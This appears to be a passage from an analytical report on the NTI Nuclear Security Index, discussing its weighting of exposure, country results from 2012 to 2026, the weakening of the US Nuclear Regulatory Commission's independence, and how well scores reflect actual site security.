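| Openness | Public declarations of civilian stocks and of military stocks | None |

Several of the theft questions are about bookkeeping, such as the use of material balance areas, which are parts of a site where the operator records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. If the records show more material than is there, someone may have stolen the difference. These records are little help against saboteurs, who don't need to take anything.

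The questions on radiological consequences cover a different way of deciding what to protect most. Rules against theft are usually strictest for the material most useful in a bomb, but rules against sabotage should be strictest where an attack would release the most radiation. That could mean guarding a cooling pump more closely than a store of fresh fuel.

Economist Impact found that some countries appeared to use the IAEA's categories of nuclear material for both theft and sabotage, though the IAEA does not apply them to sabotage. Economist Impact gave credit only where a country's regulations specifically linked the level of security to radiological consequences. This was difficult to judge, because regulators also consider those consequences when they write safety rules.

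NTI also adapted some of the shared questions, such as those on surveillance, armed response and police training. A country can therefore get different marks in the two rankings for questions with the same name.

### What happens to a country in both rankings

A country with the same marks in every shared category would still get different totals in the two rankings because the weights differ. Australia scored 93 in the 2023 materials ranking. With full marks for its number of sites and the same marks in the other four categories, it would have scored 94 in the sabotage ranking.

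The gap is much wider for a country with high exposure. Suppose a country matched Australia in those four categories but got zero for exposure in both rankings. With the 2023 weights, its scores would be:

Theft: (0.19 × 0) + (0.27 × 89) + (0.19 × 96) + (0.19 × 100) + (0.16 × 89) = 76

Sabotage: (0.05 × 0) + (0.30 × 89) + (0.23 × 96) + (0.23 × 100) + (0.19 × 89) = 89

The country would score 13 points lower for theft, even with the same marks for laws, guards and regulators, almost entirely because the theft ranking gives more weight to exposure. One argument for giving exposure less weight in the sabotage ranking is that a government can send highly enriched uranium abroad, but if it closes a power plant it has to replace the electricity.

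### How countries leave the materials ranking

Ten countries have left the materials ranking by removing all or most of their material, according to NTI:

- **Before the 2014 edition:** Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam
- **Before the 2016 edition:** Uzbekistan
- **Before the 2018 edition:** Argentina and Poland

Governments can earn points for reducing their stocks before they reach the 1-kilogram threshold. Economist Impact checks whether each country has taken steps over the past four years such as dismantling nuclear weapons, stopping reprocessing, sending material abroad, or converting research reactors or naval vessels to low-enriched fuel. Stocks can also rise and fall as power reactors use mixed oxide fuel, and the researchers record changes that are part of that cycle as no change.

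A country that leaves gets a new score in the support ranking, based on far fewer questions, so its scores before and after the move are not comparable. Its departure can also change the ranks of the countries that remain. If the top seven left, every other country would move up seven places without having done anything.

In the first two editions, NTI stopped scoring a country's site security when the country left the materials ranking. The sabotage ranking changed that for most of the ten. All except Austria and Vietnam were in it in 2023. Hungary, Sweden and Ukraine, for instance, no longer have enough bomb material to be in the materials ranking, but they still run large power reactors.

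### Why NTI does not rank countries on radioactive sources

NTI's unscored review of radioactive sources, the Radioactive Source Security Assessment, covers all 176 countries and areas. NTI describes it as a qualitative overview.

Many of its questions have yes-or-no answers. NTI asks whether a country has an independent regulator for radioactive sources, a national registry, the authority to inspect sites, and laws that explicitly require security as well as safety. It also asks whether exporters need a licence for sources in the IAEA's most dangerous category. Other questions cover international commitments, the risk environment, and support for alternative technologies, such as X-ray machines that can replace radioactive sources in some hospital equipment.

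NTI could score many of these answers, and its description of the 2026 assessment doesn't explain why it hasn't. One likely obstacle is the difficulty of measuring how much radioactive material each country has. Weapons-usable nuclear material is in 22 countries, and researchers can at least estimate how much each has. But radioactive sources are in hospitals, factories and oil fields almost everywhere, and a government without a registry may not know how many are on its territory.

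A good score would also be hard to interpret. The main international standard, the IAEA's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, is not legally binding. A dirty bomb would do far less damage than a nuclear explosion, so experts might reasonably disagree about how much security is enough.

But leaving out scores makes poor performance less visible. NTI reports that most governments that pledged to secure radioactive sources have not written those pledges into national law. A ranking would show which governments were furthest behind, and newspapers could report their positions, as The National did for the UAE. If governments improve their security partly to climb the ranking, as Roger Howsley of the World Institute for Nuclear Security expected, this assessment gives them less reason to act.

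### Should exposure count in the score?

The United States came 13th of 32 countries in the first materials ranking and would reportedly have come second if the ranking had not counted exposure. Anyone who rates countries on a catastrophic risk, including the risk from advanced AI, has to decide which result is more useful.

The case for counting exposure starts with how much extra sites add to the risk. Suppose that each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful theft in any year, independently of the others. A country with one site then has a 0.1 percent chance of at least one theft in a year. For a country with 100 sites, the chance is:

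1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent

The second country faces a far greater risk of theft, even though it protects each site as well as the first does. A score that left this out would be a poor guide to where theft is most likely.

Counting exposure also rewards governments for getting rid of material, which NTI calls the most important step to prevent theft. If NTI left exposure out, a country could cut its stock from 100 kilograms to 2 without gaining any points. Exposure also reflects recent decisions. According to NTI, France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom all increased their stocks in the three years before the 2023 edition. A rating of how well governments manage the risk should arguably count that against them.

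On the other hand, no government could dispose of a large stock of nuclear material between two editions. With the 2023 weights, a country that got zero for exposure and full marks for everything else would look mediocre, scoring 81 against Australia's 93. The ranking would therefore mislead a reader who wanted to know which country had the best rules to copy.

Adding the two together is also a questionable way to measure risk. Full marks were worth 19 points for exposure and 27 for Security and Control Measures. So, other things being equal, a country with the smallest exposure and only 30 percent of the marks for security would tie with a country that had the largest exposure and full marks for security. But a weak rule does more harm where there is more to steal, and multiplying exposure by weakness would capture this better than adding them.

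Some statistical evidence suggests that exposure and governance are different things. The weights in NTI's 2023 data models come from principal components analysis, which finds the combination of measurements that accounts for the most variation between countries. This method gives large weights to measurements that tend to rise and fall together and small weights to those that vary separately. NTI reports that it cut the weight of exposure from 19 percent to 3 percent in the materials ranking and from 5 percent to zero in the sabotage ranking. The most likely explanation is that a country's exposure has little to do with its scores in other categories.

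This suggests that a single total hides information, because readers can't infer a country's exposure from its governance or the other way round. It doesn't mean that exposure is unimportant, since NTI warns that the method doesn't account for how much each measurement matters for security.

Within the exposure category, the same analysis gave zero weight to the size of the stock, 14 percent to sites and transport, and 86 percent to whether the stock was growing or shrinking. So the trend in the stock seems to vary with the other scores much more than its size does. The trend also reflects recent government decisions, while the size is largely inherited.

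The best solution is probably to publish separate scores for exposure and governance, and to count changes in the stock toward the governance score. NTI could also count reductions in the number of sites toward that score, so governments would still get credit for moving material to fewer places. The two largest holders, Russia and the US, would then both have seen their governance scores fall in 2026. NTI attributes Russia's decline mainly to its suspension of international cooperation and its production of more weapons-usable material, and the US decline mainly to the reduced independence of its nuclear regulator. Neither country would lose governance points for the size of the stock it built during the Cold War.

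## What have the seven editions found?

Governments improved nuclear security quickly in the index's first years and more slowly from about 2016. In 2023 and 2026, NTI reported declines in nuclear security among the countries that hold weapons-usable material. NTI measures these changes with rescored results.

### Quick gains between 2012 and 2014

Australia, Hungary and the Czech Republic led the first materials ranking in 2012. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea came last, and the United States tied with Belgium for 13th place, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012). Russia came 24th of 32. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Security Remains a Problem* (2012) explained that Russia lost points for its many sites and its stock of more than 500 tons of nuclear material.

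Seven countries removed all or most of their material over the next two years, and others took on new legal duties. NTI's progress report, *Global Nuclear Security Gains*, lists 12 countries as new parties to the 2005 Amendment, including Argentina, Israel and Mexico. Five more joined a separate treaty that requires governments to make nuclear terrorism a crime. China and India paid into the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund for the first time.

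None of this did much for military stocks. International rules cover only a small share of weapons-usable material. When the 2014 edition came out, NTI's president, Joan Rohlfing, compared this to an aviation system whose rules covered only 15 percent of planes, which she said nobody would trust (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security*, 2014).

### Slower progress from 2016

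Only one country gave up its nuclear material between the 2014 and 2016 editions. The Express Tribune reported that NTI also found no improvement since 2014 in several areas of securing highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Only nine of the 24 countries holding such material scored well on cybersecurity, according to Exchange Monitor.

Some of the slowdown was probably unavoidable. Countries with small civilian stocks could send them abroad, and many already had. The nine countries with nuclear weapons made up 28 percent of the countries in the materials ranking in 2012 and 41 percent by 2018, and none was about to give up its whole stock.

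Individual countries were still improving. NTI's *As Final Head of State Nuclear Security Summit Approaches* named Japan as the most improved country in 2016, and India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as the most improved nuclear-armed countries. Finland led the new sabotage ranking. NTI (2018) reported that Japan had gained more points since 2012 than any other country by reducing its stock and tightening its rules on insiders, physical protection and cybersecurity.

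Australia shared first place with Switzerland in 2018. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Kramer, in *Nuclear theft and sabotage threats remain high, report warns*, that each held only 1 to 3 kilograms of material, too little for a bomb. The table compares some countries' ranks in 2012 and 2018.

| Country | Materials ranking, 2012 (of 32) | Materials ranking, 2018 (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1st | 1st (tied) |
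| Hungary | 2nd | Left the ranking |
| Czech Republic | 3rd | Left the ranking |
| United States | 13th (tied) | 12th (tied) |
| Iran | 30th | 21st |
| Pakistan | 31st | 20th |
| North Korea | 32nd | 22nd |

Changes in rank between 2012 and 2018 are misleading because some countries left the ranking. The United States moved up one place, but the number of countries below it fell from 18 to nine. North Korea moved up ten places but was last in both years. Ranks also don't show how far apart countries' scores are. According to NTI's *Building a Framework for Assurance, Accountability, and Action* (2018), Israel scored 58 in 18th place and India scored 46 in 19th. Iran scored 37 and North Korea 24.

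By 2020 the slowdown in average improvement had spread to all three rankings, according to NTI's *Progress on Global Nuclear Security Has Slowed Significantly* (2020), although Pakistan made large gains. Holgate (2020), in *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index*, linked the slowdown to the end of the Nuclear Security Summits. The timing fits, since leaders no longer had a meeting at which to announce new measures. But a composite index would tend to show slower progress anyway, because countries can't earn the same point twice and usually make the easiest reforms first.

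### The first fall in the median, in 2023

In 2023 the median score of the 22 countries that hold weapons-usable nuclear material fell by 2.5 points, the first decline in the index's history. Eight of them had enlarged their stocks since 2020, and NTI gives two other reasons for the decline, which slower reform can't explain.

One reason was that governments had become less open with each other. Eleven countries lost points on international assurances, the indicator for steps such as inviting foreign experts to review security. Only Belarus and the United Kingdom gained points, both by hosting peer reviews. The other reason was that political instability and crime had made conditions more dangerous. Risk Environment scores fell in 12 countries, compared with five in the 2020 edition.

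These changes matter, but they don't show that guards or locks got worse. A government can lose points for a political crisis without repealing any security rules. Under the 2023 weights, a 10-point fall in a country's Risk Environment score lowers its total in the materials ranking by 1.6 points.

NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security* reports that the median score for Global South countries with little or no weapons-usable material rose by 3.5 points, the second-largest rise NTI had recorded for countries without such material. Nuclear security was therefore improving in countries that smugglers might pass through, while scores fell in countries with material to steal.

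### Russia and the United States in 2026

NTI's latest findings are mostly about the United States and Russia, which together hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. The overall US score fell by 10 points between 2023 and 2026, the largest fall by any country between editions. Russia's fell by 7 points, continuing a decline that began in 2020. The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 15, 2026* (2026) includes NTI's summary of these results. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, called the results evidence of a "historic lapse in nuclear security leadership" in NTI's *Russia and United States Retreat from Nuclear Security* (2026).

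One main cause of the decline in Russia's score was its production of weapons-usable material. NTI estimates that Russia has made 4,000 kilograms since the 2023 edition, enough for more than 300 weapons. That is a lot of new material to guard, but it adds less than 1 percent to the more than 500 tons Russia already had. The lower score therefore reflects the direction of Russian policy more than a large increase in the amount a thief could steal.

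The effect of the other main cause, Russia's suspension of international cooperation, is harder to measure. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism had 89 members before it paused its work, far more than the successor that the United States set up with Romania. NTI says the full effect on security will only become clear in time. One likely effect is that foreign specialists know less about how Russia protects its sites, so security there could get worse without anyone outside Russia noticing.

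The United States has suspended some international cooperation too, but NTI attributes most of the country's decline to the reduced independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. NTI says three executive orders issued in 2025 undermined that independence and weakened accepted principles of security culture, the habits and attitudes that lead staff to take security seriously.

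### Weak rules elsewhere and 12 countries that made progress

The problems go well beyond these two countries. Only about half of the countries and areas with material or facilities require staff to report suspicious behaviour, and fewer than a quarter require annual cybersecurity assessments. NTI calls an annual assessment the bare minimum now that attackers use AI, citing an incident earlier in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

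Joint exercises between a site's guards and outside forces became more common until the early 2020s. No country has added a requirement for them since 2023, and only Finland and Switzerland have begun to require them every year. France, Slovakia and Belarus have no such requirement, though all three get much of their electricity from nuclear power. In NTI's view, progress in strengthening regulators and technical institutions has stopped.

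Stocks are also growing outside Russia. Countries that reprocess spent fuel are accumulating plutonium, and several are adding highly enriched uranium, though the global stock of it is slowly shrinking.

NTI contrasts this record with that of 12 countries it regards as a new driving force in nuclear security. It says they have kept improving their own rules, helped other governments and worked more closely with international institutions. The group includes long-standing leaders and newcomers. Jordan, Senegal and the United Kingdom are probably members, since NTI invited their officials to the launch to represent countries "leading by example".

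The United Kingdom is probably in the group, which shows that progress can be uneven. It improved its assurances to other countries in the 2023 edition, but it was one of the eight countries that had enlarged their stocks. Senegal has no nuclear power plants, so its contribution must be mostly in law, training and cooperation.

The United Arab Emirates, which entered the sabotage ranking only in 2020, is now fourth, The National reports. Finland, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom held the top five places in 2018, so at least two of them now rank no higher than the UAE. The UAE built its nuclear industry recently and could write modern security rules from the start, which may have made its rise easier.

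### What happened to the US nuclear regulator

The US Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975 to regulate commercial reactors, and soon afterwards created the Department of Energy, whose job includes promoting nuclear power. The separation was meant to keep officials who wanted more reactors from deciding whether they were safe. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Safeguarding Public Trust*, the NRC's independence depends on this separation, on limits to the president's power over commissioners, and on the NRC's control over its own rules. The Trump administration has put pressure on all three since February 2025.

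*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes a February 2025 executive order that made independent agencies send every "significant" regulatory action to a White House office for review. The NRC and that office must now agree on the text of a draft rule before the NRC can publish it, and the president decides if they can't agree. The White House has used this power even on routine matters such as certificates for fuel storage casks. Because the negotiations are private, the public can't tell which parts of a draft came from the NRC's engineers and which from the White House.

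In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed further orders on nuclear power. One required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, reorganise itself and review new reactor designs within 18 months. It also assigned to the agency an official from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk once led. The administration argued that excessive regulation had held back nuclear power for decades.

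The following month Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. The law lets a president remove commissioners only for cause, and Hanson called the dismissal illegal. Annie Caputo, a Republican who had wanted lighter regulation, resigned that summer. She gave family reasons, though people who knew her told Camacho that she was protesting or expected to be fired. In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh chair, which was less unusual than firing Hanson because presidents have always chosen the chair. The NRC also lost more than 10 percent of its staff in a year, about a third of them through government buyouts.

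The NRC's separation from the Department of Energy has also weakened. A senior legal adviser at the department sits on a steering committee that recommends changes to the NRC. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that this adviser had expected the agency to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the energy and defence departments had already approved. Wright said he had rejected the idea. Another person familiar with the meeting where this was discussed disputed his account and said the adviser only wanted the agencies to review designs at the same time.

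Some of the changes since then directly concern security. In February 2026 NRC staff proposed cutting inspection hours at power plants, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the commission approved the plan, which cuts resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent and for security inspections by about half. The security cuts also affect the mock attacks that test a plant's guards.

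In June the NRC proposed new security regulations in response to the May 2025 order. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long pressed for stricter nuclear regulation, criticised the proposal in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), saying it would let plant owners weaken their defences against terrorists to save money. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026), Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, argues that the agency is abandoning the lessons of the September 2001 attacks.

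### Can a regulator share the government's goals and stay independent?

Nieh defended the agency at a conference in June 2026, three months before NTI published its scores, saying that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026). He agreed with the administration that the NRC should license reactors faster because the country needs more power, but said faster licensing would not compromise safety.

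He has a point, because a regulator can work to a deadline set by elected politicians and still reject an unsafe design. Congress has also told the NRC to move faster, so the pressure does not come only from the White House. The commission appears to have kept its formal powers. Two Energy Department officials told Camacho that the official from the cost-cutting office had not instructed commissioners how to vote on any specific matter.

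But Nieh's reply doesn't address the main complaint, which is about who makes the final decisions. A president who can settle disputes over a draft rule, and who has already fired a commissioner, has strong influence over the agency even without giving orders on individual cases. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. They spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check their account, but the executive order on rule reviews is public.

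Some of the criticism comes from people who want more nuclear power. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactors, told Camacho that White House reviews were slowing the NRC down. One draft rule on fusion energy was ready in May 2025 and still with the White House the following February. She also thought the administration was beginning to value the NRC more and that it was "not too late to fix this".

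Allison Macfarlane and Steve Burns, who chaired the NRC under Obama, have criticised White House involvement, but Burns welcomed new guidance that lets NRC staff observe the Energy Department's work with reactor developers. Burns will judge the NRC mainly by what it does with designs that the Energy Department or the military has already approved. If the NRC sometimes rejects them or demands expensive changes, Nieh's argument will look much stronger.

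### Did American nuclear security get worse?

The US score clearly reflects a change in institutions. The president has more control over the regulator than he had in 2023, and public documents show how he got it. An index that relies on public information could therefore detect the change. If the White House had put the same pressure on commissioners in private, NTI would have had much less evidence of it.

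With half the resources for security inspections, the NRC will probably take longer to notice a plant with poorly trained guards or broken alarms. The agency also seems to have been slow to fix known problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities in May 2025. GAO says the security of radioactive sources is among the areas that need attention. But agencies often leave such recommendations open for years, so the NRC's delay is weak evidence that political interference made things worse.

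There is much less evidence that the plants themselves are easier to attack. The June security rule was only a proposal, and plant owners have to follow the existing regulations until the NRC replaces them. A plant that gets fewer inspections may keep the same guards and fences. Weaker oversight makes future failures more likely, but it isn't evidence that any have happened.

The size of the fall also depends heavily on how NTI calculates scores. An independent regulator was worth 9.7 points in the 2023 sabotage ranking, so a judgment on that one question could account for most of a 10-point drop. The record fall therefore does not show a record loss of protection. A country that started with a high score can also fall a long way and still have better rules than most.

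The NRC's independence matters more for sabotage than for theft. Most American weapons-usable material belongs to the weapons programme and the navy, and the Energy Department and the military guard most of it themselves. The NRC mainly regulates commercial reactors, though it also licenses private plants that make naval fuel from highly enriched uranium. Trump's orders are therefore much more relevant to who checks the defences of power plants than to the risk of a thief getting into a weapons site.

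The score could also recover faster than the agency. A future president could revoke the orders in a day, and NTI might then restore the points for an independent regulator in the next edition. But replacing experienced inspectors and rebuilding an inspection programme would take years.

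## Do high scores mean good security in practice?

A high score is good evidence that a country has sensible security rules. It is weaker evidence that the guards, alarms and managers at a particular site work as those rules require. NTI assumes that sites in countries with good rules usually follow them, but outsiders can rarely check because governments keep the details of site security secret. Some evidence is available from two well-known security failures, American mock attacks, and comparisons of the scores with other ratings of the same countries.

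### Rules on paper and guards at the gate

NTI said in the first edition that the index was not a facility-by-facility review of "guns, guards, and gates". It accepts that assessments of individual sites would provide important information, but considers them impossible for now.

A rule protects a site only if the operator follows it, the equipment works and staff react properly when an alarm sounds. Even then, the attackers may be stronger than the rule's writers expected. A site may also have excellent guards in a country that publishes no rules. NTI's assumption allows for such exceptions, and the ranking can still be useful if countries with better rules have better-protected sites on average.

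### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for the US government. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the outer wall of the storage building. The Energy Department's inspector general later criticised broken security equipment and a poor response to the alarms.

Six months earlier, NTI had given the United States 100 out of 100 for Security and Control Measures, a score matched only by Australia, Hungary and the United Kingdom. It had full marks for physical protection at its sites and for its ability to respond to an attack. Its overall score was lower, at 78, mainly because it had so much material at so many sites.

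The break-in had no visible effect on the next edition. NTI (2014) gave the United States 98 for Security and Control Measures, the highest score of any country and the same as the rescored 2012 figure. The method should produce this result, since the United States still had the same kinds of rules, but a measure of how well guards do their jobs would surely have gone down.

In its 2014 report, NTI called the incident a serious security breach and used it to argue that military material isn't necessarily better protected than civilian material. NTI also noted that civilian contractors guard some of the American stock, and that the deputy commander of US Strategic Command had lost his post over allegations related to gambling. This argument is in tension with NTI's practice of giving some secretive countries credit for military control of their sites.

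The case shows that a country with a perfect score for its rules could fail to stop three unarmed activists at the fences around one of its most sensitive sites. It does not show that a thief could have entered the building or taken uranium, since the activists did neither.

### The sabotage at Doel

In August 2014 an insider at Belgium's Doel nuclear power plant drained the lubricating oil from a turbine, causing about €30 million in damage. Prosecutors never charged anyone.

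That January, NTI had given Belgium 79 points and named it one of the three most improved countries, along with Canada and Japan. Belgium had passed new nuclear security legislation, and its score for Security and Control Measures had risen 17 points, more than any other country's.

| Country and edition | Overall score | Rank | Security and Control Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, January 2012 | 78 | 13th of 32 (tied) | 100 |
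| United States, January 2014 | 77 | 11th of 25 (tied) | 98 |
| Belgium, January 2012 | 78 | 13th of 32 (tied) | 85 |
| Belgium, January 2014 | 79 | 10th of 25 | 73 |

Belgium's security score appears to fall in the table because the table shows the scores NTI published at the time, which were based on different sets of questions. The 17-point rise implies a rescored 2012 score of 56, compared with the 85 NTI originally published. Changing the framework therefore lowered Belgium's score by 29 points, a much larger change than its new laws produced.

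Doel is weaker evidence against the index than Y-12 is, because NTI did not yet rate protection against sabotage. But the index did include questions about insiders, who can help with theft as well as sabotage. NTI now says the failure to charge anyone suggests several deficiencies, including an inadequate Belgian system for reporting suspicious behaviour. That is plausible, but without knowing who the saboteur was, nobody can say whether colleagues had noticed anything worth reporting.

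Two incidents cannot refute a claim about what is likely. A proper test would compare how often security fails at similar sites in high-scoring and low-scoring countries. Simply counting known incidents would make open countries look worse than they are, because they are more likely to admit to them. Protesters who break into an American site can talk to reporters and stand trial in public, while North Korea could probably keep a similar break-in secret.

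### What mock attacks revealed

In the 1990s the NRC tested security at US nuclear power plants directly by having a mock attack team try to get past the guards. Lyman compares the exercises to a sophisticated version of laser tag. The attackers won if they simulated destroying enough safety equipment to cut off cooling to the reactor core. The NRC supplied the attackers and chose the scenarios, with help from contractors who had served in special forces.

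By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested (47 percent) had failed. The owners had strengthened security before the tests, so an attack without warning might have succeeded more often.

All these plants were in the same country and answered to the same regulator, so an index of national rules would have given the same score to the 30 plants that passed and the 27 that failed. A thief or saboteur needs only one weak site, and a national score can't show which sites are weak, even if NTI's assumption holds for countries on average.

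The later history is more favourable to NTI. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required plants to prepare for a larger attacking force, and in 2005 Congress required the NRC to run mock attacks at every plant every three years. Lyman says about 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year, a far lower rate than in the 1990s, even though the assumed attackers became stronger. The stricter rules probably improved security, though public pressure and extra spending may have helped too. But Congress had also ordered an outside body to check the results, so the lower failure rate is evidence only that rules work when someone enforces them.

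### The end of the NRC's own exercises

*US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) reports that the NRC revealed plans in early April to phase out the mock attacks it leads. By 2028, plant owners will run the exercises while NRC staff watch. According to Lyman, the commissioners chose this after a request from the industry's trade association, although their own staff had not offered it as an option.

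The industry had made a similar proposal in the late 1990s. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's test team, objected that the agency would rubber-stamp whatever the industry thought it could afford. The NRC was about to adopt the plan anyway when the September 2001 attacks made it politically impossible. Lyman likens the new exercises to professional wrestling and doubts they are legal under the 2005 law.

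Lyman is a committed critic, and the change has some arguments in its favor. Plant-run exercises should cost the NRC less, and observing inspectors can still object to a weak attack. But an owner who chooses both the attackers and the scenario has an obvious reason to make the test easy. The change will also make it harder to compare results with those from earlier years.

The index may barely register any of this. In the 2023 sabotage ranking, the question on tests and assessments supplied 2 of the 5 points for on-site physical protection, so the most a country could lose on it was:

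100 × (2 ÷ 5) × 0.22 × 0.30 = 2.6 points

The United States might lose even less if it still requires plants to hold exercises. NTI's 2026 framework gives more credit for regular testing, but a requirement to test regularly is weak evidence of how hard the tests are.

Regulators can also weaken a rule without changing its name. Lyman says the NRC's proposed security regulations would redefine radiological sabotage to exclude a deliberate meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, if projected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. A researcher checking whether the country requires protection against sabotage would answer yes both before and after the change.

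NTI could make the index better reflect security in practice by asking governments what share of their sites pass an independent test each year. The American figures show that a country can publish a total without naming the plants that failed. But countries would have an incentive to set easy tests, so NTI would also have to ask who played the attackers and who chose the scenario.

### Does the index measure security or good government?

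Without site data, we can at least check what else high-scoring countries have in common. NTI compared its 2023 materials ranking with three other measures. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation the two measures share.

| Measure | Correlation with the NTI score | Shared variation |
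|---|---|---|
| Regulatory quality, from the World Bank | 0.89 | 79% |
| Peacefulness, from the 2022 Global Peace Index | 0.87 | 76% |
| Income per head | 0.76 | 58% |

These correlations are high enough to predict a country's nuclear security score fairly well from the World Bank's measure alone, even though that measure records perceptions of how well a government makes and carries out policy in general and is not specific to nuclear sites.

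A supporter of the index could reasonably welcome these correlations. Governments that regulate banks and factories well probably regulate reactors well too, so a measure of nuclear security unrelated to regulatory quality would be suspicious. A sceptic could reply that NTI has spent a great deal of effort finding out which countries are well governed, which was already known. The correlations fit both views because none of the three measures records what happens at nuclear sites.

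The NTI scores also partly match the World Bank and Global Peace Index scores because NTI's Risk Environment category measures some of the same things. Countries also lose points in the Global Peace Index for militarisation, and countries with nuclear weapons tend to lose points in the NTI Index for their large stocks.

The scores that NTI published for 25 countries in 2014 allow a rough check on how much this overlap matters. The correlation between the total score and Risk Environment is about 0.74. The correlation between Security and Control Measures, which contains no questions about politics or corruption, and Risk Environment is about 0.62. So rules on guards, accounting and insiders tend to be better in well-governed countries, but more than half of the variation in them is not explained by the Risk Environment score. Russia scored 80 for its rules and 21 for its risk environment,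 while Norway scored 67 and 100.

The index therefore contains information about nuclear rules that a general governance rating would miss. That information is easier to see in the category scores than in the total. With so few countries, a few extreme cases such as North Korea can strongly affect any of these correlations.

### Why the quantity of material got no weight

NTI's principal components analysis probably gave the size of the stock no weight because of how the method works. It chooses weights w₁, w₂ and so on to maximise the variance (the spread between countries) of:

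w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Here, each x is a country's score on one indicator, and the squared weights must add up to 1. Without that limit, larger weights could increase the variance indefinitely.

Suppose three indicators each have a variance of 1. The first two, on guards and staff vetting, have a correlation of 0.8, and the third, on the size of the stock, is uncorrelated with either. Combining the first two gives a variance of 1.8, compared with 1 for the third alone. The method therefore gives equal weights to guards and vetting and zero to the stock, even if the size of the stock matters more to thieves than anything else.

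NTI's published scores show a similar pattern. In 2014, the correlation between countries' scores for Quantities and Sites and their scores for Security and Control Measures was only about −0.11. The United Kingdom had a very large stock and strong rules, India had a large stock and weak rules, and Iran had a small stock and weak rules.

NTI notes that the method is valid only if large differences between countries are real rather than measurement error. That assumption is doubtful for countries that publish little. If researchers give a secretive government low marks on many questions because they can't find its rules, those marks will be correlated, and the correlation will appear in the analysis as an important pattern. The main difference found between countries could then partly reflect how open they are rather than how secure they are.

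### India's complaint about its rank

The 2014 edition placed India 23rd of 25 countries, below China in 20th place and Pakistan in 22nd. The ranking was unpopular in India. In *How To Read the NTI's Nuclear Materials Security Index*, Prabhu (2014) praised the project but argued that several of its measures were unfair.

Prabhu thought penalising countries for large stocks of nuclear material was like calling everyone who drinks an alcoholic. India needs plutonium for its plan to use thorium as a reactor fuel, and its nuclear submarine runs on highly enriched uranium. Prabhu also argued that a country can behave responsibly without signing every treaty. He compared giving points for donations to nuclear security bodies with papal indulgences. On political unrest, he saw little in common between mass protests in Delhi after a gang rape and a Taliban attack on a Pakistani military base that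 housed nuclear material.

These are fair criticisms of the questions, but they do not explain why India ranked below Pakistan. The table applies the 2014 weights to the three countries' scores.

| Category | Weight | India | Pakistan | China | Effect on India's total compared with Pakistan's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and Sites | 16% | 22 | 22 | 34 | 0.0 |
| Security and Control Measures | 29% | 37 | 40 | 72 | −0.9 |
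| Global Norms | 17% | 71 | 63 | 88 | +1.4 |
| Domestic Commitments and Capacity | 20% | 47 | 85 | 81 | −7.6 |
| Risk Environment | 18% | 32 | 19 | 38 | +2.3 |
| Total | 100% | 41 | 46 | 64 | −4.8 |

India tied with Pakistan on quantities and beat it on treaties and the risk environment, the three categories Prabhu objected to. If NTI had dropped them and kept the relative weights of the other two, India would have trailed Pakistan by 17 points instead of 5.

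Most of the gap came from domestic law and regulation, where Prabhu largely agreed with NTI. He called the lack of an independent nuclear regulator perhaps India's gravest failing. He also cited a 2012 report by India's national auditor and acknowledged weaknesses in record-keeping, background checks and internal surveillance. NTI reported that India, Iran and North Korea were the only countries with weapons-usable material that had no independent regulator.

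The score still doesn't show that Pakistan's plutonium was harder to steal than India's. Pakistan's military plays a major part in guarding the stock, so an independent regulator may have little say over the most dangerous material. NTI gave Pakistan the point because the regulator existed, but its practical value is much harder to judge from outside.

The order of the two countries also changed between editions. India ranked ahead of Pakistan in 2012, behind it in 2014 and ahead again in 2018. NTI (2020) reported that Pakistan had improved the most of any material-holding country after adopting new regulations on physical protection, cybersecurity and insider threats. These were real changes to its rules, but a gap of a few points does not prove that one country's sites are safer.

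### Does secrecy deserve a low score?

NTI marks countries down for secrecy on the grounds that it reduces other countries' confidence. India's complaint also raises the question of whether this is fair.

NTI wants only fairly limited openness. In the first edition, it looked at whether a government had published the broad outlines of its security arrangements, declared how much material it held and asked for an international review, but it did not ask for details of the protection at particular sites. The United Kingdom and the United States both got full marks for transparency in 2012, so having nuclear weapons does not rule out this kind of openness. Prabhu, too, blamed some of India's problems on an "irrational devotion to secrecy".

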